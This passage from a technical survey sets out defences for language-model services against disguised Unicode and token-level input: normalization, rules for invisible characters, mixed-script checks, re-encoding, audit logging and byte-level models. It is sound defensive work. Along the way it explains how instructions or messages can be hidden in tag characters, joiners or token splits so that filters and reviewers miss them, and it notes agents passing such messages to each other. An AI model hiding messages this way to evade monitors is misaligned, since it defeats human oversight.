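NFC is enough to give canonically equivalent strings the same binary form, as the Unicode Consortium guarantees. NFKC catches more disguised text but can also change its meaning. For example, it turns ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, into R, which the same proof may use for something else. Project documentation on Code Maven quotes advice from the W3C, the web standards body, to normalize only when necessary and preferably only inside other algorithms.

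Davis and Suignard's email rules require the part of an address before the @ sign, which software has to match, to be in NFKC. The display name in quotation marks needs only NFC and may contain mixed scripts and emojis. Prompts are more like display names, so NFC suits them better than NFKC.

File names need a third approach. If an agent converted "m².txt" to "m2.txt", it might open a different file. It is safer to compare a name with its NFKC form and, if the two differ, ask the user.

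The guard can still check an NFKC copy as well, as long as that check only adds warnings and doesn't replace the main check on the exact string.

### Which invisible characters to keep

Graves warns that stripping all zero-width characters would break Indic text and emojis, and recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use. A service can do this by keeping each character only where it has a proper function:

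| Character | Where to keep it | Cost of removing it everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Between letters that would otherwise connect, or after a virama | Misspelled Persian and Malayalam words |
| Zero-width joiner | After a virama, or in a known emoji | Misshapen Sinhala words, emojis split into parts |
| Tag characters | In a known flag emoji | Plain black flags |
| Variation selectors | After a character that has the variation in question | Wrong character forms in some Japanese names |
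| Direction marks | In text that mixes writing directions | Misplaced punctuation |

A virama is a sign in Indic scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. The joiner rules for letters come from Davis and Suignard, who cite the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" as one that is wrong without its non-joiner. Their rules require a letter before the joiner, so they would remove the joiner from the emoji of a woman at a computer. Emojis therefore need a separate list of valid sequences.

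These rules remove long runs of zero-width characters, but some hidden information can remain. In Tamil, most of the joiners the rules allow make no visible difference. If a text had 20 places where such a joiner was allowed, a sender could hide 20 bits by choosing whether to put one in each place. A service that handles a lot of Tamil could use a stricter rule suggested by Davis and Suignard.

Deleting invisible characters is a poor choice for source code. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant why two variable names that look identical don't match, and the cause is an invisible character in one of them. After deletion, the assistant would receive code without the fault. Replacing the character with a visible escape such as "[U+200B]" would let the assistant find the problem. But escaping every character in a long run would pass any hidden message to the model in a form it could decode.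 For long runs, a note such as "37 invisible characters removed" is safer.

### Blocking or warning

To detect words that mix scripts, Davis and Suignard take the set S(c) of scripts to which each character c belongs and compute the intersection:

R = ∩ S(c), over all characters c in the word.

If R is empty, the word mixes scripts. "Toys-Я-Us" does, because T belongs only to Latin and Я only to Cyrillic. A program that splits words at hyphens would miss it, since each piece uses a single script. Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as part of every script, so a Latin word with some letters replaced by mathematical ones passes the test. The guard's NFKC copy covers that case.

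NFKC can also make ordinary text appear to mix scripts. In "µm", for micrometre, it replaces the usual micro sign, which belongs to every script, with a Greek letter next to the Latin "m". The script check therefore works better on the NFC string.

Many mixtures are normal. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ notes that Latin letters are common in text in other scripts and gives the example of an Arabic phrase containing "RSS". Davis and Suignard define levels of strictness that help to separate ordinary mixtures from suspicious ones:

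| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII only | Basic English characters | Circle |
| Single script | Any one script | сор (Russian for litter) |
| Highly restrictive | Also Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Tシャツ (Japanese for T-shirt) |
| Moderately restrictive | Also Latin with one other common script, except Greek or Cyrillic | Arabic with "RSS" |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |

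A service that flagged only words failing the moderately restrictive level would ignore the Japanese and Arabic examples but still flag "Toys-Я-Us". If it blocked flagged words, this false alarm would cause it to reject the message. According to the FAQ, the role of look-alike characters in spoofing is also "often overstated", because most phishing relies on other tricks. For ordinary text, a warning that the guard combines with other evidence is therefore better than a ban. Davis and Suignard describe a similar "soft no" for registering names, which an applicant can appeal.

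Blocking makes more sense for tag characters outside flag emoji, since they have no proper use there. AWS offers this through Bedrock Guardrails, which rejects the whole message instead of cleaning it. AWS advises customers to test the setting on their normal traffic first. AWS's sample phrases for the filter include tag letters that also occur in the England flag emoji, so harmless messages could trigger it.

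The rules also need updating as Unicode changes. The Unicode Consortium announced significant revisions to the table of look-alikes in Unicode 18 (Unicode Consortium, 2026), and its widely used software library, ICU, moved to that version in October (Unicode Consortium, 2026). Davis and Suignard warn that a skeleton computed with one version may not match one computed with another. A service should therefore update all its parts together, recompute stored skeletons and record the version in its logs.

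### Re-encoding and string-only interfaces

A service can prevent users from choosing how words are split by accepting only strings and encoding them itself. If it accepts token IDs, it can decode them and encode the text again. Either way, the main model receives canonical tokens.

*Adversarial Tokenization* discusses both defences but argues that re-encoding is a complete solution only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that each token sequence matches exactly one string and each string matches exactly one token sequence. Real vocabularies don't meet this condition. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". The paper reports 8,381 such pairs of tokens in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

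These pairs make re-encoding lossy, but they don't defeat the defence. Suppose two token sequences d₁ and d₂ decode to the same text, so that κ(d₁) = κ(d₂). Then

τ(κ(d₁)) = τ(κ(d₂)),

and the model receives the same IDs in both cases, however many duplicates the vocabulary has. The service can no longer tell from the new IDs whether the user sent 330 or 235317, but the defence doesn't depend on that. It needs only an encoder that always gives the same result for the same text. A tokenizer that was bijective for all token sequences would have no non-canonical tokenizations, so there would be nothing to defend against.

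The counts probably also overstate how many tokens are interchangeable. Tokens for incomplete characters stand for different bytes in a full sequence, but they all become the error symbol when a program decodes them one at a time. Llama 3 has more pairs than vocabulary entries (128,256) because n entries with the same text form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A group of 129 error-symbol entries would account for 8,256 of Gemma 2's pairs, and a group of 787 would account for 309,291 of Llama 3's.

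In practice, the details of re-encoding matter more than duplicates. The encoder has to treat the written forms of special tokens as ordinary text, or it may create actual special tokens. It should also run after the service joins the parts of a message, because joining can change the canonical tokens, as when "no" and "body" become "nobody".

A service could instead reject non-canonical input, but this would block some harmless traffic between models, because ordinary answers sometimes contain non-canonical tokens.

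*Adversarial Tokenization* adds that string-only interfaces take away token-level access that some developers need for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. They also don't protect open models, which anyone can run with any token IDs. A provider could reduce the first problem by accepting token IDs only for those jobs and re-encoding everything sent to a chat model.

### Messages between agents

One agent's output often becomes another agent's input, so it needs the same cleaning as a user's message. So do web pages, files, tool results and the stored text that Schwarz warned about. A service can record which version of the cleaning rules it applied to each stored text and clean the text again if the rules change.

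Services that send answers in small pieces can't clean each piece separately, because the next piece may begin with an accent that belongs to the previous piece's last letter, or with the second half of an emoji. The service has to hold back the last few characters until it knows what follows.

Cleaning text and passing only strings between agents removes messages hidden in invisible characters or token boundaries, but not those hidden in word choice.

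Graves also suggests watching for tool calls that convert unusual code points into letters, since models with a Python tool decoded hidden text this way. Programmers write such code for legitimate reasons too, so a call like this is stronger evidence of decoding hidden text when the message contained invisible characters.

### What to log and how to display it

A log that allows a later audit needs several versions of each message:

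- the raw bytes
- the cleaned string, with any flags
- the token IDs that the model received or produced
- the versions of the tokenizer, the Unicode data and the cleaning rules

The token IDs take little space. GPT-2's nine tokens for the proverb need 36 bytes at four bytes each, compared with 33 for the text. The log also needs the tokenizer's version, because the IDs are meaningless without the tokenizer that produced them. An auditor can decode the IDs to check that they match the saved text, then re-encode the text to find non-canonical passages.

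Logging raw messages is riskier because they can contain personal data and passwords. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* recommends inspecting the raw text at the gateway, since application logs often contain only the cleaned version. It suggests recording the number and positions of tag characters and a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) instead of storing everything. A hash can show whether a later copy is identical but can't restore a lost message. A compromise is to keep all raw messages briefly and only the flagged ones for longer.

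Reviewers also need software that shows what a normal screen hides. A review document from the Unicode Consortium warns that displaying nothing for an unknown code point can mislead a reader, and one comment in it proposes showing � instead. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by paultendo, reports that compilers, editors and code review tools began to flag suspicious direction marks and look-alike identifiers after researchers disclosed attacks that used them.

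A transcript viewer could do the same, using the rules for keeping characters to choose what to mark. If it marked every joiner in emoji and Persian words, reviewers would soon ignore the marks. It should also show the marks in colour or in a separate panel, because a user can type "[U+200B]" as ordinary text.

### What each measure covers

| Measure | Closes | Leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
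| Strict encoding check | Different readings of invalid bytes | Misleading text in valid UTF-8 | Past software failures, no known test with language models |
| NFC | Different code points for the same é | Homoglyphs, invisible characters | Guaranteed by the standard |
| Removing invisible characters | Most hidden instructions and messages | Visible attacks, joiners in permitted places | Measured only for removal of all format characters |
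| Mixed-script flags | Many single-letter substitutions | Words written entirely in look-alikes | No known test on prompts |
| Re-encoding or string-only input | Token splits chosen by a user | Misspellings, under-trained tokens | Follows from a deterministic encoder |
| Logging token IDs | Loss of token boundaries and special tokens | Computation inside the network | Exact record, but unknown benefit for monitors |
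| Viewers that show code points | Characters that reviewers can't see | Meaning hidden in word choice | No known test with reviewers |

Dimgba and Williams tested removal with a program that deleted every format character, including the joiners that Persian and emojis need, so their result doesn't show how well a selective rule would work. Graves and AWS recommend removing tag characters but didn't measure how much this reduces successful attacks.

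The false alarm rate is equally uncertain and will differ between a service for English-speaking office workers and one for programmers or Tamil speakers. Developers can measure it by running ordinary messages in each language through the cleaning step and counting how many it changes or flags. People who read those languages then need to check a sample, because a missing joiner can look harmless to anyone else.

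## Training methods and architectures that depend less on token boundaries

Even after developers clean and re-encode text, a misspelled word reaches the model in unfamiliar pieces. Developers can also change the model itself by training it on several splits of each word, restricting its output to canonical token sequences, or building it to work directly on bytes.

### Skipping merges at random

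Ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) always splits a given word the same way. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varies the splits during training. At each step, the encoder lists the merges it could apply, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. It then makes a new list, so a dropped merge can return, and it stops when no merges remain after the drops. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays split into single characters.

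Without dropout, the word "unrelated" goes through eight merges:

| Step | Merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + e | u, n, re, l, a, t, e, d |
| 2 | a + t | u, n, re, l, at, e, d |
| 3 | e + d | u, n, re, l, at, ed |
| 4 | u + n | un, re, l, at, ed |
| 5 | at + ed | un, re, l, ated |
| 6 | re + l | un, rel, ated |
| 7 | rel + ated | un, related |
| 8 | un + related | unrelated |

At step 7, rel + ated is the only merge available. With p = 0.1, the encoder drops it one time in ten, leaving the word as un + rel + ated. Dropping other merges leads to un + relat + ed or u + n + relate + d.

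Provilkov and colleagues trained translation systems with p = 0.1 and used ordinary BPE when translating. The training text became about 1.25 times as long in tokens, but translation took only about 3% longer. From German to English, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 32.7 to 34.2. On input with spelling mistakes, it rose from 29.7 to 32.0, although the training data had no added misspellings.

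With a lot of data, varying the output as well as the input lowered the score. On 16 million English–French sentence pairs, ordinary BPE scored 34.4, varying only the input scored 34.8, and varying both scored 33.7.

Dropout also makes training include intermediate pieces that ordinary encoding nearly always joins into longer tokens. It should therefore leave fewer under-trained fragments like " practition", though the study didn't count them.

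### Splitting tokens after encoding

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) encodes text normally, then repeatedly picks a random token and tries to split it into two smaller vocabulary entries. It makes pn attempts for a text of n tokens, so p = 0.1 increases the token count by at most 10%. It works with any tokenizer and can be added late in a model's training. A 50-million-parameter model pretrained this way later learned games about the letters in words almost perfectly, and it did no worse on standard benchmarks.

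Splitting tokens into pairs can't produce every tokenization. Steger and colleagues point out that it never turns "revolution" into re + vol + ution, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Their alternative, Uniform-K, draws with equal probability from all tokenizations at a chosen distance from the canonical one.

A Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on the letter games with canonical tokenization, scored 94.0%, but random splits lowered its score by 29.8 points. When training included one extra split per ten tokens, the drop was 11.7 points with StochasTok and 4.8 with Uniform-K. With five extra splits per ten tokens, both drops were below one point. Good results on random splits don't guarantee good results on the worst ones, since splits chosen to cause wrong answers reduced the canonically trained model's score to 6.1% and that of the model trained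 with Uniform-K to 69.6%.

The loss in performance depends on when and how much the splits vary. Steger and colleagues also pretrained a small model with one extra split for every two tokens, five times the rate that Sims and colleagues normally use. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text and fell from 474.7 to 30.3 on split text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. Part of this loss arises because the model also learns to write split tokens. Developers can avoid that in fine-tuning by splitting the requests and keeping the answers canonical. The translation systems similarly did best when only their input varied.

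These studies tested translation, letter games, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but none measured refusals. The gains may also be smaller in larger models, which Zheng and colleagues found can already read many unusual splits. The closest evidence on refusals comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fragmented prompts and closed the gap only by making the models refuse more in general. A useful next experiment would split harmless and harmful requests at the same random rate, so that a broken-up word no longer signals harm.

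### Models that write only canonical tokens

Softmax gives every token some probability, so even a model trained only on canonical text assigns a little probability to non-canonical sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* presents two ways to remove this probability without further training.

The exact way is to condition on the whole text being canonical. If p(d) is the model's probability for the token sequence d, the new probability is

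g(d) = p(d) / Z for canonical d, and 0 for all others,

where Z is the sum of p(d) over all canonical sequences. Z is also the chance that a text sampled from the original model is canonical throughout. One could sample from g by generating complete texts and discarding the non-canonical ones, but this wastes a lot of work.

Blocking tokens during generation takes less compute. After GPT-2 writes "t", for example, the software would block "he", because "the" has its own token, and scale up the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This slightly distorts the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose half of a model's texts begin with A and half with B, and a fifth of those beginning with A are non-canonical, while all those beginning with B are canonical. The canonical texts then have total probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. Conditioning on the whole text being canonical keeps this ratio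 of 4 to 5, while blocking step by step makes A and B equally likely.

Vieira and colleagues measured how well each version predicted news articles from the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia text. The table gives the average log-loss in bits per text, where lower is better.

| Model and text | Original | Blocking step by step | Conditioning on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, news | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
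| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The improvement is about 1% at most. Its value in the last column always equals −log₂ Z, so for Llama, 1.4 bits means Z = 2⁻¹·⁴, or about 0.38. Only about 38% of the texts this model generates freely would be canonical from beginning to end. Dong and Qin found far fewer mismatches, probably because they sampled answers to specific problems.

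A third version builds the restriction into the model before fine-tuning, so the model no longer has to learn which sequences are canonical. After fine-tuning on news, GPT-2 small reached 143.6 bits with the restriction and 143.7 without it, so nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning.

The restriction could help oversight more than prediction, because re-encoding a saved answer would always return the original token IDs. It doesn't stop users from submitting unusual tokens, and Vieira and colleagues warn that it may make models less robust to rare or noisy text.

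It also needs care at the end of a prompt. In the proverb with an added space, "one" after a lone space is non-canonical, so a strict rule would block the correct answer. Pre-tokenization causes further exceptions. For example, whether two line breaks in a row are canonical depends on what follows, and the researchers had to correct their test by hand for such cases.

### Models that work on bytes

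A byte-level model has no subword vocabulary. A typical token covers several bytes, so running a large network on every byte takes more compute than running it on every token. Recent designs therefore use a small network to combine bytes into groups, a large network to process the groups, and another small network to turn the result back into bytes.

The *Byte Latent Transformer* (BLT; Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) groups bytes into patches according to how predictable the text is. A separate small model estimates the entropy of the next byte, and a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the G is hard to predict and forms its own patch. The e after it is also hard to predict, so it starts a second patch, which runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict.

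H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025), learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. For each byte t it computes

b(t) = ½ [1 − cos(q(t), k(t − 1))],

where q(t) and k(t − 1) are learned projections of the vectors for this byte and the previous one. A new group starts when b(t) is at least 0.5, which means that the two vectors point in clearly different directions. H-Net can repeat this process to combine groups into larger ones. It often separates words correctly even when someone has removed the spaces.

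Both teams tested their models on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible of four continuations. They changed the text in five ways, such as dropping letters or randomizing capitals. The last column shows how much of the models' accuracy above chance (25%) remained after these changes.

| Model | Original text | Altered text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 1 trillion training tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 59% |
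| BLT 8B, same training data | 80.6% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 times as much data | 80.7% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Token-based model, 1.3B | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22% |
| H-Net with two levels, same computing budget | 62.2% | 40.9% | 43% |

The byte-level models did clearly better than token-based models trained on the same data, but Llama 3.1 matched BLT by training on far more data. It still did much worse at spelling. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, BLT scored 54.1%, Llama 3 27.5% and Llama 3.1 20.0%.

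Switching to bytes is also not enough by itself. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, a simple byte-level model kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on altered text, but it scored no higher on that text than the token-based model with the same computing budget. The 37% is high because the byte-level model also did badly on the original text.

### What bytes solve and what they leave

| Problem | In a byte-level model |
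|---|---|
| Many token sequences for one string | One UTF-8 byte sequence per string |
| Under-trained vocabulary entries | 256 byte values, of which 13 never occur in valid text |
| Invisible characters | Still present, such as E2 80 8B for a zero-width space |
| Homoglyphs | Still different, with 61 for Latin a and D0 B0 for Cyrillic а |
| Refusal of misspelled requests | No known test |

Users can't choose the byte sequence for a string, but the way the model groups those bytes can still vary. BLT groups bytes into patches that depend on the preceding text and on an entropy threshold, which Pagnoni and colleagues lowered from 0.6 to 0.1 after training to improve results. To reproduce a run, an auditor would therefore need the threshold as well as the bytes.

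A byte-level model may even read invisible text more easily, since it receives the regular pattern in tag characters directly. It could still fail to refuse harmful requests with unusual spellings if its safety data lacks those spellings, because switching from tokens to bytes doesn't add them. The robustness tests measured understanding but not refusals.

### Faster generation and cheaper conversion

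Work since late 2025 has mostly tried to make these models practical. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) attribute the models' limited use to slow generation. BLT writes one byte at a time and has to load model weights from memory at each step. Their fastest variant fills in a block of bytes in parallel. With 16-byte blocks, it needs an estimated 87–92% less memory traffic than BLT, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 74.3% to 66.9% in a model with three billion parameters. In another variant, the small output network drafts several bytes, and the full model checks them and keeps those before the first mistake. This reduces memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) also generates several bytes at once.

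*SOMBRERO* (2026) measures and steers where models place boundaries in their input. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, 2026) controls how strongly the model compresses its input, which made training more stable than a fixed compression ratio did.

Developers can also convert an existing model. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns the token-based Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model with 39.3 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The new model first learns to reproduce the original's behaviour and is then trained as a whole. The converted model remains competitive on standard benchmarks and is much better at understanding characters. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converts models in a similar way, using H-Net's design.

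### Replace tokenizers or design them better?

Hwang and colleagues argue that tokenization is a handcrafted step in systems that otherwise learn everything from data, and that learned methods tend to outperform handcrafted ones as data and computing power grow. In their larger comparison, the two-level H-Net overtook the token-based model after 30 billion bytes of training, and its lead kept growing. Pagnoni and colleagues argue that vocabularies limit efficiency. Llama 3 increased the average token length to 4.4 bytes from Llama 2's 3.7, but needed an embedding table four times as large. BLT can use eight-byte patches without a larger vocabulary, which would cut the computation needed to generate text by nearly half.

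Alqahtani and colleagues respond that byte-level models move the design problem elsewhere. The network has to learn word structure itself, sequences get longer, and learning boundaries during training can be unstable. They would rather developers chose the tokenizer's training data to suit its intended languages and uses, tested the tokenizer, and revised it along with the model. Many groups can't afford to train a new model, so adapting an existing tokenizer is often the realistic option. Minixhofer and colleagues, who favour bytes, agree that "tokenizer-free" is a misnomer, since UTF-8 is itself a tokenizer and was designed mainly for the Latin script.

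The objection that these architectures are inefficient has weakened. BLT and H-Net match token-based models trained with the same amount of computation. The 2026 variants address slow generation, although their savings are estimated from memory traffic, not measured as speed. All of this evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters.

Existing investment in token-based models may be the bigger obstacle. Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025 that all leading language models still used subword tokens. They suggested that byte-level models trained from scratch can't keep up with the constant improvements in data and post-training for token-based models. Open models from 2026 such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 still have vocabularies of about 250,000 tokens.

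Conversion avoids much of that expense but can carry over problems from the original vocabulary. At each byte, Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest token from that vocabulary that ends there. This gives leftover fragments some training, because " practition" now matches inside every " practitioner". But a token whose full string never appears in the conversion data would still contribute an embedding that the model never learned to use.
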